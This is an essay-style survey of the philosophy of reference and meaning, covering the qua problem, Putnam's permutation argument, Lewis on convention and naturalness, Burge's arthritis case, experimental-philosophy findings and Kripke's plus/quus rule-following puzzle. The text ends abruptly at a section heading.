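A glass of water is a sample of water, but also of liquid, drink and hydrogen compounds. Someone who points at it to name the stuff inside is in causal contact with all of these, so that contact doesn't determine whether she named it as water or as a liquid. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Kripke's condition that the kind must include "almost all" of the sample doesn't help, because every tiger in a sample of tigers is also a mammal.

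One solution is for the speaker to have a more general term in mind, such as "this liquid", just as someone learning "sepia" needs to know that it is a colour word. Peter Geach held that someone who names Nixon by pointing must mean "that man" and not, for example, "that nose". In a footnote to *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke objected that the general term might be false of the thing named. Lot, in the Bible, could have named his guests believing they were men, when they were angels. Later speakers don't need to know the general term either. A mathematician's wife who overhears him muttering "Nancy" can use the name while wondering whether Nancy is a woman or a Lie group (a kind of mathematical structure). These are good objections to making the general term part of the name's meaning, but they don't explain why "Nixon" named the man and not his nose.

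For kinds, even a general term may not be enough to fix the meaning. Heavy water is made of oxygen and a heavier form of hydrogen. It looks like ordinary water, and any glass of water contains a little of it, but animals die if it is the only water they drink. Heavy water is the same liquid as ordinary water if "same" means having the same chemical elements in the same proportions, but a different liquid if the weight of the atoms matters. Someone pointing at a glass of water in 1750 could not have intended either answer.

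Externalists can respond that a speaker intends to name whatever kind explains the sample's look and behaviour. This is a description, so it brings back part of the view that Kripke rejected for names. The concession is small, since the speaker still doesn't need to know which kind that is. But it means that the world can fix the reference of "water" only after speakers have somehow settled which of its features count.

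### Jade, pencils and banknotes

Sometimes a sample contains more than one kind. For a long time people used "jade" for a hard, usually green stone that they carved into ornaments. In 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that it was two minerals: nephrite, a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron, and jadeite, a silicate of sodium and aluminium. Both count as jade. If "jade" referred to whatever the early samples were made of, jadeite would not count, because Chinese craftsmen had been carving nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite from Burma reached them in quantity.

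Kripke said that if a sample of "gold" turned out to be seriously mixed, we might sometimes declare that there are two kinds of gold and sometimes drop the word. Putnam thought that pointing at a sample carries "fallback" conditions, which apply if the sample isn't what the speaker assumed. Speakers may always have intended "jade" to cover anything with the right look and toughness if no single mineral lay behind it, though it is hard to find evidence of such an intention from before 1863. If people could just as correctly have kept the word for nephrite, then the chemistry alone did not fix its extension, and their choice helped to do so.

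Putnam's account is harder to believe for artefact words, though he thought it covered them and most other general terms too. A mechanical pencil and a wooden one have very different insides, but both are pencils because of what people make them for. If someone invents a pencil that works in an entirely new way, the hidden structure of earlier pencils won't show that it isn't one.

With words for institutions, the relevant facts can lie entirely outside the object itself. A perfect forgery of a banknote is physically identical to a genuine one, but the central bank didn't issue it. A shopkeeper can be wrong about which notes are money, so what her word "money" applies to still depends on facts outside her head. But these are facts about what other people have done, which leaves open whether everyone could be wrong about them at once.

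### Reshuffling what words refer to

Putnam later argued against the kind of realism he had defended in 1975. One of his arguments starts from the idea that words refer to whatever makes the sentences we accept true. He showed that very strange assignments of reference make those sentences true just as well as the ordinary one does.

Suppose only three objects exist, the Sun, Earth and the Moon, and a language has three names and two predicates. "Is a star" is true of the Sun. "Orbits" is true of two pairs, Earth with the Sun and the Moon with Earth. We can reinterpret every expression by replacing the Sun with Earth, Earth with the Moon, and the Moon with the Sun.

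| Expression | Ordinary reference | Reshuffled reference |
|---|---|---|
| "the Sun" | the Sun | Earth |
| "Earth" | Earth | the Moon |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | the Sun |
| "is a star" | the Sun | Earth |
| "orbits" | Earth–Sun, Moon–Earth | Moon–Earth, Sun–Moon |

Before the reshuffle, "The Sun is a star" was true because "is a star" applied to the Sun. The sentence is now about Earth, and it is still true because "is a star" now applies to Earth. "Earth orbits the Sun" is now about the Moon and Earth, in that order, and it is still true because "orbits" now applies to that pair. "The Moon is a star" was false and still is, because it is now about the Sun, and "is a star" no longer applies to the Sun.

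This works for every sentence in the language. Call the replacement π, so that π(Sun) = Earth. A name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and a predicate that applied to the set F now applies to the set of all π(y) with y in F. Because π never sends two objects to the same object, π(x) is in the new set exactly when x was in F, and the same holds for pairs. Because π reaches every object, sentences with "some" and "every" keep their truth values too. Sentences built with "and" and "not" keep theirs because the truth values of their parts haven't changed. The argument holds for a domain of any size.

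Putnam let the reinterpretation vary with the circumstances, so that asking what would have been true if things had been different would not rule out the reshuffle. Where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, as is actually the case, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words refer to cats and mats. Where no cat is on a mat, they refer to two kinds of thing that are never on one another. "A cat is on a mat" then has its ordinary truth value in every possible circumstance.

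A natural response is that stars, not planets, cause people to say "star". Putnam replied that this is just more theory. "Cause" is another word, and we can reshuffle its reference along with the rest, so that "stars cause people to say 'star'" stays true. Realists answer that the causal connection itself fixes reference, not the *sentence* about it, and that an interpretation can make the sentence true without respecting the connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as something of a stand-off. Some realists accept that reference is indeterminate and deny that a mind-independent world requires it to be determinate.

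The realists seem to have the stronger case here, but they still have to say which connection matters and why. The argument does establish that the truth values of our sentences, even across every possible circumstance, don't determine what the words in them refer to, so something else must.

### Are some properties easier to refer to?

In papers of 1983 and 1984, David Lewis suggested that the something else is naturalness. Some properties mark real similarities between things, and others are arbitrary collections. Stars resemble one another in ways that matter to physics. If we reshuffled the whole universe, "star" might apply to a planet, a teacup and a shoe, which have nothing in common except the reshuffle. In his theory of interpretation, mentioned earlier, naturalness counts alongside the truth of what speakers say. Both interpretations in the table do equally well on truth, so naturalness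 decides between them. Like the realists who appeal to causes, Lewis insisted that naturalness constrains interpretation whether or not anyone has a theory about it.

If naturalness helps fix meaning, the world must have a ranking of properties that doesn't depend on human language or interests. Lewis thought that physics aims to discover the most natural properties, such as mass and charge, and that other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. A definition of "chair" in terms of mass and charge would be astronomically long, and it is hard to believe that the ranking determines whether a beanbag is a chair. The ranking can also conflict with how people use a word. If gravitational dominance is the more natural boundary for "planet", naturalness is a reason to say that everyone who called Pluto a planet from 1930 on was wrong.

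Someone who finds a ranking of properties by naturalness mysterious can still accept a more modest version, on which the properties that matter to physics and biology also explain what people notice and how they learn to sort things. But then causal relations between speakers and the world explain much of what Lewis used naturalness to explain.

### What people say about Gödel and water

Much of the case for externalism depends on readers agreeing that "Gödel" wouldn't refer to Schmidt and that XYZ isn't water. Machery, Mallon and colleagues tested whether people agree in *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (2004). They gave stories in English to 31 students at Rutgers University whom they classified as Western, and to 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. Two of the stories followed the Gödel case. In one, all John has heard about Gödel is that he proved the theorem. The students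 had to say whether John, when he uses the name, is talking about the person who really discovered the theorem or the person who claimed the credit.

Each student scored one point for every Gödel story answered in Kripke's way. The Western students averaged 1.13 out of 2 (about 57% of answers) and the Chinese students 0.63 (about 32%), a statistically significant difference. Even the Western students were far from unanimous. The other two stories followed Kripke's example of Jonah, in which nobody did the things that people associate with the name. On these, the Western students averaged 1.23 and the Chinese students 1.32, which was not a significant difference. The team had predicted a difference for both kinds of story, reasoning that Westerners tend to pay more attention to causes, so the results only partly support this explanation.

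The question was also ambiguous. Kripke had noted that someone who mistakes Jones for Smith and says "Smith is raking the leaves" in one sense refers to Jones, though "Smith" is still only Smith's name. Similarly, a student could think that John is in some sense talking about whoever proved the theorem, and still agree with Kripke about whose name "Gödel" is. Sytsma and Livengood (2011) identified a related ambiguity and found that it affected how Westerners answered. Later cross-cultural experiments controlled for this ambiguity and still found variation, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

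Stanley (2008) pointed out in *What Kripke Should have Said* that the Gödel case is only one of Kripke's many arguments against the description theory. The Feynman and Peano cases, for example, don't depend on it. Mallon, Machery and colleagues argued more broadly in *Against Arguments from Reference* that philosophers should stop deriving substantial conclusions from theories of reference, because a theory that accommodated the variation would no longer support those conclusions.

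An externalist can consult speakers' intuitions even though speakers can be ignorant of what their words refer to. Speakers may not know the nature of water, but their reactions to imaginary cases are still evidence about whether they intend "water" to apply to whatever shares a sample's hidden nature or whatever shares its appearance. These reactions are weaker evidence about reference in general, since asking students whom John is talking about is close to asking them for a theory. What people do with a name once they learn the truth would be better evidence. People who learn that Dedekind discovered the axioms stop saying that Peano did, rather than concluding that Peano was Dedekind.

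Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe tested the Twin Earth case in *Water Is and Is Not H2O* (2020). In four experiments, people tended to say that the Twin Earth liquid is water in one sense but not in another. The researchers concluded that people have two criteria for water, one based on its underlying nature and the other on its observable properties. If this is right, Putnam described only one of these. The Twin Earth argument can still work for that sense of "water", but Oscar would not have been simply mistaken to call a glass of XYZ "water".

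## How does a community give a word its meaning?

Even if water's chemistry determines what "water" applies to, speakers must have made the word depend on chemistry rather than on appearance and taste. People usually attribute this to social practice, a phrase that covers several mechanisms. Speakers can coordinate on a use of a word, defer to other people about it, and hold one another to what they say with it. They can also build institutions around a distinction that they would describe wrongly if asked.

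### Conventions that nobody agreed to

A community may give a word its meaning by convention, even if its members never agreed on what the word would mean. Bertrand Russell mocked the idea of such an agreement by imagining a parliament of elders, none of them yet able to speak, who agree to call a cow a cow. Quine asked what a convention could be if nobody had ever convened. Lewis answered in *Convention* (1969) that people can follow a convention without having agreed to it.

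One of his examples comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people called back, each got a busy signal, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents got into the habit of having the original caller call back. Having the other person call back would have worked almost as well, but once most people followed the habit, everyone had a reason to follow it too.

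According to Lewis's definition, a regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if and only if:

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. if all but one conform, everyone prefers that the remaining person conform too;
5. there is an incompatible regularity that everyone would have preferred in the same way, if all but one had conformed to that instead.

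All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

The definition can explain how a signal gets a meaning. Lewis used the example of Paul Revere, who waited for a church sexton to signal with lanterns how British soldiers were coming. In a simplified version, the soldiers are equally likely to come by land or by sea. The sexton sees which route they take and hangs one or two lanterns. Revere sees only the lanterns and warns people about one of the routes. Both men get a payoff of 1 if Revere warns about the right route and 0 if he doesn't. The table shows each man's average payoff for some of the plans they could follow.

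| Sexton's plan | Revere: one lantern means land, two mean sea | Revere: one lantern means sea, two mean land | Revere: always warn of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| One for sea, two for land | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Always one | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two combinations of plans give both men the full payoff. Neither combination is better than the other, and in each, either man would make things worse for both by changing his plan alone. A single lantern means "by land" in one combination and "by sea" in the other, and nothing about lanterns favours either meaning. If the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere always warns of land, neither can improve matters alone, but Revere learns nothing from the lantern. Lewis therefore required a coordination problem to have at least two solutions in which anyone who changed plan alone would do strictly worse.

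Lewis thought that people settle on one solution because it stands out, often because it worked before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes an alternative from Brian Skyrms, who modelled populations in which the more successful plans spread. In some signalling games these populations almost always end up with a working signal system, and chance differences in where they start determine which one. Skyrms applied signalling models to creatures from bacteria to apes, so at least simple signals don't seem to require much thought. (Whether AI agents can form conventions is a question for later.)

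### From lanterns to languages

Lewis's definition of convention covered only regularities in action, but most statements don't call for any particular action. Someone who hears that it rained in Lima yesterday will usually just believe it. In "Languages and Language" (1975), Lewis therefore extended the definition to regularities in belief. He held that a population uses a language L if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in L. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is truthful in L if she utters a sentence only when she believes what it means in L, and trusting in L if she believes what the sentences she hears mean in L.

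Under the revised definition, everyone must be truthful and trusting in L and believe that the others are, and this belief must give each of them a good reason to continue being so. A speaker's reason is practical, since she wants people to believe what she tells them. A hearer's reason is that truthful people's statements are evidence. Lewis kept the requirements that people prefer general conformity, that another language would have served, and that all this is common knowledge. English speakers are not truthful in a language in which "water" means gin, because they say "There is water in the tap" when they don't believe there is gin in it.

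The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections. It isn't clear that other people's truthfulness gives everyone a reason to be truthful, because a person who wants to deceive trusting people has a reason to lie. By contrast, almost nobody has a reason to drive into oncoming traffic. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. The language still seems conventional, even though its speakers don't know that another would have served. Dropping the requirement that people know about the alternatives would deal with this case. Burge thought that what makes a convention arbitrary is the situation rather than anyone's beliefs about it.

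Very long sentences are a harder problem. If someone utters a grammatical sentence three pages long, listeners will assume that he is trying to annoy them or win a bet. They won't trust him, so no convention of trust covers that sentence, but it still means something. The obvious explanation is that its meaning depends on what its words mean and how they are combined. Lewis's convention, however, connects whole sentences with the circumstances in which they are true, and Putnam's reshuffling argument showed that these connections are compatible with "cat" sometimes referring to cherries. A convention of truthfulness and trust therefore can't by itself determine what a word refers to. Lewis's appeal to naturalness was one way to supply what is missing.

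A convention may not need a community. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that individuals often develop conventions of their own, arbitrary patterns of behaviour that coordinate their past and future selves. For example, someone might use a red dot in her diary to mark urgent letters and know what it means when she sees it next week. If this is right, showing that a word's meaning is conventional doesn't show that it is social.

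### Relying on people who know

Deference, unlike convention, obviously takes more than one person. Putnam called his version the division of linguistic labour. Someone who buys a gold ring may be unable to tell gold from a good imitation, but she is willing to rely on jewellers, who can. Putnam thought every linguistic community has some words like "gold", which most speakers can use only because they cooperate with the few who can recognise what the words refer to. He compared words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than to a hammer, which one person can use.

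We can rely on a jeweller to identify gold without letting her decide what "gold" means. On Putnam's view, a fake that fooled every jeweller in the world still wouldn't be gold. Doctors have more authority over "arthritis", because the word applies only to joints as a result of how doctors and dictionaries use it, not because of a hidden nature.

Burge (1979) used this example in *Individualism and the mental* to argue that a community affects what its members think as well as what their words mean. His argument has three steps.

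1. A man has many true beliefs about his arthritis. He knows that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also tells his doctor that he fears it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong. Before the correction, then, he falsely believed that he had arthritis in his thigh.
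2. Now imagine that his body, his experiences and the sounds he hears and makes up to that appointment are exactly the same, but that physicians, lexicographers and informed laymen use "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments as well, including the one in his thigh.
3. In the imagined community, "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, and the man has no other word for it. It is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept, so he doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, or anywhere else.

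Burge concluded that what the patient believes depends partly on his social environment, since nothing else differs between the two cases. The doctor's correction can't explain the difference since, as Burge adds, the patient could have dropped dead as soon as he expressed his fear. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* contrasts Burge's view that the thoughts themselves differ with Putnam's slogan that meanings aren't in the head, which suggests that only the world outside differs.

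### Does the patient just have a different concept?

An individualist, who thinks that a person's concepts depend only on that person, can reject the first step. Perhaps the patient has his own concept, which philosophers sometimes call "tharthritis", that also covers the ailment in his thigh. On this view, his belief that he had tharthritis there was true, and he was wrong only about the English word. The same belief would be true in both of Burge's communities.

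The patient's reaction is some evidence against the view that he has a private concept of arthritis. He treats the doctor's remark as correcting his belief about his leg, and doesn't claim that he meant something else by the word and was right all along. The view would also apply to almost everyone, because most people understand most medical words incompletely. If each of them had a private concept, a patient and a doctor who both said "arthritis is painful" would only seem to agree.

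Brian Loar gave the individualist a better argument. Suppose the patient goes to France and learns the word "arthrite" without realising that it translates "arthritis". He sincerely says in English that he has arthritis in his thigh and denies it in French. He is rational, so he seems to have two concepts, though the two words have the same public meaning. Gabriel Segal goes further and argues that the concept the patient expresses with "arthritis" needn't apply only to arthritis.

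Loar's case shows that public meaning leaves out something important about how the patient thinks, but it less clearly supports Segal's conclusion. Someone might know a neighbour as "Mr Hill" and read novels by "J. Hill" without realising that they are the same man. The reader thinks about Hill in two ways, but both names refer to one person. The patient could similarly have two ways of thinking about a single disease.

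Burge's argument also causes trouble for Lewis's account, which, as Jackman points out, requires each speaker to have concepts that don't depend on the rest of the community. If Burge is right, speakers don't have such concepts. An individualist can say that they do, but then the patient and his doctor no longer really share a language, which is what Lewis set out to explain. Signalling conventions among animals suggest a partial solution, since communication may begin before anyone has concepts borrowed from a language, and richer concepts could develop along with it. But this would no longer explain all linguistic meaning in terms of what individuals already think.

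### Answering for what one says

Lewis's definition of convention also leaves out the idea, present in the doctor's correction, that a speaker *ought* to use a word in a certain way. Margaret Gilbert gives the example of a social circle that has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, though hardly anyone still sends them. She thinks people there still ought to send them, even though the regularity in behaviour that Lewis requires is gone. Lewis replied to this kind of objection that conventions tend to become norms, since people come to expect conformity and reproach those who let them down. Gilbert thought conventions and norms were more closely connected than that.

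Robert Brandom starts with norms. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he describes an assertion as a move that changes what the speaker is committed to and what others may do in response. Suppose Ann says that the liquid in a jar is water. She is now committed to the claim that it is drinkable if clean, and she can't consistently add that it is petrol. If Ben asks how she knows, she owes him a reason. Until someone challenges her, Ben may repeat the claim, and if someone challenges him, he can refer them back to Ann. Each participant keeps track of what everyone, including herself, is committed to and entitled to say, a practice Brandom calls scorekeeping.

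On this view, the meaning of "water" depends on its inferential role, the pattern of inferences that connects it with other words. A parrot may squawk "red" at red things as reliably as a person does, but it can't infer that those things are coloured. Brandom's account doesn't need definitions either, because people can treat the inference from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" to "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh" as a good one without any list of conditions for "west".

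Lying is less of a problem for Brandom than for Lewis. A liar breaks Lewis's convention, but she takes on the same commitments as an honest speaker, and others can hold her to them. Brandom's main difficulty is that what follows from a sentence depends on what else a person believes. If Ben believes that all the liquids in that cupboard are poisonous, he will infer from Ann's remark that there is poisoned water in the jar, while Ann infers that she can have a drink. If every inference contributed to meaning, Ann and Ben would mean different things by "water". If only some do, we need to know which, and that requires something like the distinction between meaning and belief that Quine attacked.

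Brandom argues that people can communicate without associating the same inferences with a word, as long as each can work out what the other's claim commits them to from either person's point of view. He also denies that a use is correct just because the community accepts it, but philosophers disagree about whether his account justifies that denial.

### Words whose users misdescribe them

Sally Haslanger has argued that people can be wrong about the distinction their own practice follows. In a 2006 paper on social kinds, she contrasts the "manifest" concept, which people take themselves to be applying, with the "operative" concept, which best fits what they do. "Parent" is one of her examples. People may define a parent as someone who produced a child. But a school that invites "parents" to a meeting is inviting the people who look after its pupils, including grandparents and foster carers,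 and does not expect a sperm donor to attend.

Haslanger applies the same idea to race and gender. Many people have taken race words to mark deep biological differences between groups. She argues that the people these words are applied to are united by a social position, which others assign them based on appearance and supposed ancestry. On this externalist view, users of the words have been referring to a social kind without realising it, much as people referred to H2O before they knew any chemistry.

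"Parent" also shows that a practice can support more than one meaning. The school's invitations go to the people who look after a child. But if someone challenges an invitation, the secretary may well say that a grandmother isn't "really" a parent, and such corrections are part of the practice too. An advocate of the operative concept has to explain why the invitations should count for more than the corrections. Haslanger chooses partly by asking what purpose we want a word to serve, and critics have objected to some of the results. In 2000 she proposed defining women partly by their subordination, which implies that a female person who isn't subordinated in any way is not a woman.

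### How alike are people's concepts?

All this would matter less if everyone who used a word had much the same concept. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured how far that is true for words about animals and politicians. They asked people to rate how similar the animals or politicians were to one another and to judge which features they had. They then sorted the patterns of answers into clusters, without deciding in advance how many there would be. Because any sample will miss some of the rarer patterns, they also estimated the total number with a statistical method ecologists use to work out how many species live in a place from the ones they catch.

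One study found at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of the concepts behind even common nouns. If ten variants were equally common, two people chosen at random would have the same one only a tenth of the time, though the chance would be higher if some variants were more popular. People also strongly tended to believe, wrongly, that others shared their concepts. In examples given by Medical Xpress (2023), people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Most agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but they disagreed about whether he is interesting.

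The study measured what people associate with a word, so its results don't show that English has ten to thirty meanings for "seal". Two people can disagree about whether seals are graceful while agreeing about exactly which animals are seals, and they can only disagree if they are both talking about seals. Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* reports that the team deliberately avoided the debate over what concepts are. The exact number of variants also depends on how different two sets of answers must be before the method counts them separately.

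The study does make it hard to believe that people communicate by having the same concept in their heads. If the meaning of "seal" were everything a person believes about seals, people would rarely mean the same thing by it. Putnam and Burge can easily accept this diversity of concepts, because they think a speaker can have odd ideas about a thing and still share the word's meaning with the people she defers to. Brandom can accept it too, but only because he had already dropped the requirement that people share a word's whole inferential role. People's false confidence that others share their concepts might even help sustain the practice, since they use words as if there were one meaning to get right.

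### Whose usage counts?

The community that gives a word its meaning is rarely a single group. Americans use "robin" for a large thrush, and the British use it for a smaller bird from a different family. An American who has lived in Kent for ten years and says "I saw a robin" might be deferring to either group, and might not know which. Her intentions may determine which group's usage applies, but then that usage matters only because she has chosen that group.

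Experts can also differ over how to use a word. In 1893 the US Supreme Court decided whether imported tomatoes were vegetables, which were subject to a duty, or fruit, which were not. The Court accepted that a tomato is botanically a fruit, but it followed ordinary usage and classed tomatoes as vegetables because people eat them with dinner, so the duty applied. Botanists know more about tomatoes than cooks do, but that doesn't give them authority over the word "vegetable". Burge counts physicians, lexicographers and informed laymen among the people whose usage matters for "arthritis", and he chose a case in which they all agree.

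A minority can also have its own usage. Lewis allowed for conventions between just two people, so the nurses on one ward can give a word a meaning that no dictionary records. They use the word correctly by their own convention, and people outside the ward who use it differently aren't making a mistake either.

It is harder to explain how a minority could be right about a word it shares with everyone else. English lawyers long held that a husband could not rape his wife, because she had consented by marrying him. Campaigners said that husbands did rape their wives, and in 1991 the House of Lords ruled that a husband could be guilty of it. If "rape" had meant only what legal experts took it to mean, the campaigners would have been misusing the word until the ruling. They have a better case on Brandom's account, because most people already accepted that sex without consent is rape and that a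 married woman can refuse, and the campaigners could hold them to the consequence that a husband can rape his wife. But their opponents could have given up one of those claims instead, so pointing out the conflict did not settle how to resolve it.

Burge later argued that people can dispute even an accepted definition without changing the subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* describes his example of someone who fully grasps the concept of a sofa but has a strange theory about what sofas are. In Burge's story, this man suspects that sofas are really works of art or religious objects, and that the usual remarks about sitting on them conceal this. He is wrong, but his theory is still about sofas. By the same reasoning, the campaigners could question lawyers' definition of rape and still be talking about rape.

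## Can a whole community be wrong about its own word?

The campaigners against marital rape could appeal to beliefs about consent that most people already held. It is harder to see how a use of a word could be wrong if nobody disagreed with it. On the strongest social view, no such use could be wrong, because agreement among speakers makes a use correct.

Few people find this plausible at first. The main argument for it is that nothing else could make a use correct. The argument comes from Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules, and its best-known version is in Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke presented Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, without endorsing it, so philosophers attribute it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein" or, informally, "Kripkenstein".

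### Plus and quus

Suppose that every number Jones has ever added was smaller than 57. (The figure is arbitrary, but everyone has some such limit.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, given what she has always meant by "+", she should have said 5. He suggests that she has been using "+" for a function called quus, which Kripke defined as follows:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
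- x quus y = 5 otherwise

Jones's past answers fit both functions, so nothing she has said so far shows that she meant plus. Both functions give 22 for 12 + 10 and 110 for 55 + 55.

The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125. He denies only that Jones's "+" stood for adding. He doesn't question her memory, and he lets her consult every fact about her past behaviour, her body and her mind. As Boghossian (1989) pointed out in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, the problem therefore isn't about the limits of human knowledge. If someone who knew everything about Jones could find no fact that made her mean plus, no such fact would exist. The same reasoning applies to what she means today, so no fact would settle that either.

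Kripke thought the sceptic's suggestion was obviously false. But if it is false, some fact about Jones should make it false. That fact must pick out addition rather than quus, which means giving "+" the right extension for every pair of numbers, including those she has never considered. It must also show why she is justified in answering 125 and isn't just guessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls these requirements the extensionality condition and the normativity condition. Most philosophers accept the first, but they disagree about what the second requires and whether to accept it.

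Kripke's main example comes from arithmetic, so mathematics isn't obviously exempt. Even the definition of "prime number" relies on the word "divides". People have done only finitely many divisions, and a sceptic can invent a rival meaning for "divides" that fits them all. Ordinary words face the same problem. Nelson Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green before a certain time and blue afterwards. If that time is still in the future, every past use of "green" also fits the meaning "grue".

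### Looking for the fact

Jones may protest that she learned a method rather than a list of answers. To add two numbers, she can count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case the answer is 5. She could explain "count" with further instructions, but she would have to interpret those too. This is much the same regress that prevents definitions from giving every word its meaning.

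Mental images don't help either. Someone who pictures a green patch when she hears "green" could still compare things with it in a grue-like way, since the picture doesn't rule this out. If Jones has a special feeling when she adds, that feeling gives her no more reason to answer 125 than a headache would.

The hypothesis that Jones meant addition is simpler than the hypothesis that Jones meant quus. But simplicity is a reason for choosing between hypotheses about some fact, and the sceptic is asking what the fact is. Lewis's appeal to naturalness, discussed earlier, was meant to answer that question, but it isn't clear that the kind of naturalness that makes some properties figure in laws of nature applies to mathematical functions.

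The philosopher Gottlob Frege thought that people who understand a word grasp its sense, an abstract object that determines what the word refers to. The sense of "plus" would determine the answer to every sum in advance. But something in Jones's finite mind has to connect her with that sense rather than the sense of "quus", and the sceptic can ask what that something is.

The remaining suggestion is that meaning addition by "plus" is a primitive state, one that doesn't consist in anything else. Kripke called this "desperate". He found it mysterious how a state of a finite mind could contain the right answers to infinitely many sums, and how Jones could know she was in that state when the state has no distinctive feeling. These complaints don't refute the suggestion, and many philosophers now defend some version of it.

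### What Jones would have said

The most popular answer is that meaning depends on what a speaker is disposed to say. Just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, Jones was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked her. On a simple dispositional theory, she means addition by "+" because she is disposed to give the sum. Kripke raised three objections.

Jones's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus to agree with addition for all the numbers she could handle and to give 5 for the rest. Her dispositions fit this new function as well as they fit addition.

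People can also be disposed to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means some other function, and 28 is the right answer.

Finally, a disposition is a fact about what Jones will or would say, but Kripke thought that what she means determines what she *should* say.

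Simon Blackburn replied to the finitude objection that ordinary dispositions also extend beyond what could actually happen. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay before it got there. In 1989 Boghossian thought Kripke hadn't ruled out this kind of reply, since scientists accept laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if ideal gases existed. But he warned that not every idealisation is legitimate. A tortoise doesn't have the ability to overtake a hare just because it would if it were much bigger and faster.

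By 2015 he had decided that Jones was more like the tortoise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he reasoned that the glass could be physically the same on Alpha Centauri, but Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, and nobody thinks this gives her the potential to be world champion.

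Jared Warren tries to answer the objection about mistakes. He counts only what Jones would say in normal situations, when she is clear-headed and not, for example, drunk or exhausted. On his theory, she means addition if, in those situations, the ratio of wrong sums to right ones tends towards zero as she answers more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone could have this disposition while meaning a quus-like function and constantly getting it wrong. That objection seems hasty, because Warren's theory implies that anyone with this disposition means addition, which rules the case out. But he still has to explain why being clear-headed should guarantee that people mostly answer correctly by their own standards.

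Boghossian argued that nobody can describe conditions that exclude mistakes without relying on facts about meaning or belief. A man called Neil might see a currawong, an Australian bird, and think it is a magpie because he believes that magpies look like that. Or he might believe that there are only magpies in the area, or that the Pope is always right and has declared this bird a magpie. There is no end to the beliefs that could mislead him. A theory that requires Neil to have none of them already needs an account of what makes a state of his brain a belief about magpies, which is what the theory was supposed to provide. This seems to be a more serious problem for dispositionalists than the length of the numbers. (Whether tests of how an LLM continues a rule can show that it has a concept is a question for later.)

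### Kripke's sceptical solution

If there is no fact about what anyone means, it seems to follow that nobody means anything by any word, including the words in this argument. Kripke called that conclusion "insane and intolerable". Wittgenstein, as Kripke reads him, accepts that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic wanted, but denies that our practice of talking about meaning requires one.

He asks when people are entitled to say "Jones means addition by '+'" and what use it is to them, rather than what would make it true. They are entitled to say it if Jones's answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially easy ones, and if her mistakes aren't as bizarre as answering 5. Saying it is useful because it helps them identify whom they can deal with. If a grocer counts the way you do, you can ask him for five apples and expect to get five. On this view, it is just a fact about human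 beings that they agree, and there is no deeper explanation.

Kripke read Wittgenstein's argument against a private language as a consequence of this solution. Wittgenstein had imagined someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation recurs. He said that whatever seems right to the diarist will be right, and "that only means that here we can't talk about 'right'". Kripke extended the point to all language. If Robinson Crusoe had been alone since birth and confidently called a blue thing "green", nothing about him, considered in isolation, would entitle anyone to say he was wrong. In a community, other people's responses provide a check. Kripke thought we could still say that Crusoe follows a rule, because we can judge him by our community's criteria.

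Boghossian replied that we don't need to mention a community. We can say that Jones means addition if she has answered most of the questions so far with the sum. A man who knows he is drunk requires Jones to get the sums right, not to agree with his arithmetic, before he credits her with understanding "+". So "the sum" doesn't just mean the answer that we would give, as a defender of Kripke might think. Even if we always consult the community before attributing meaning, this would show only that our language is social, not that every language has to be.

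Kripke's solution also doesn't imply that communal agreement makes an answer correct. He said he wasn't giving conditions under which someone really follows a rule, since that would be another attempt to find the missing fact. Someone who holds that view needs a further argument.

### Nothing fixes the next use

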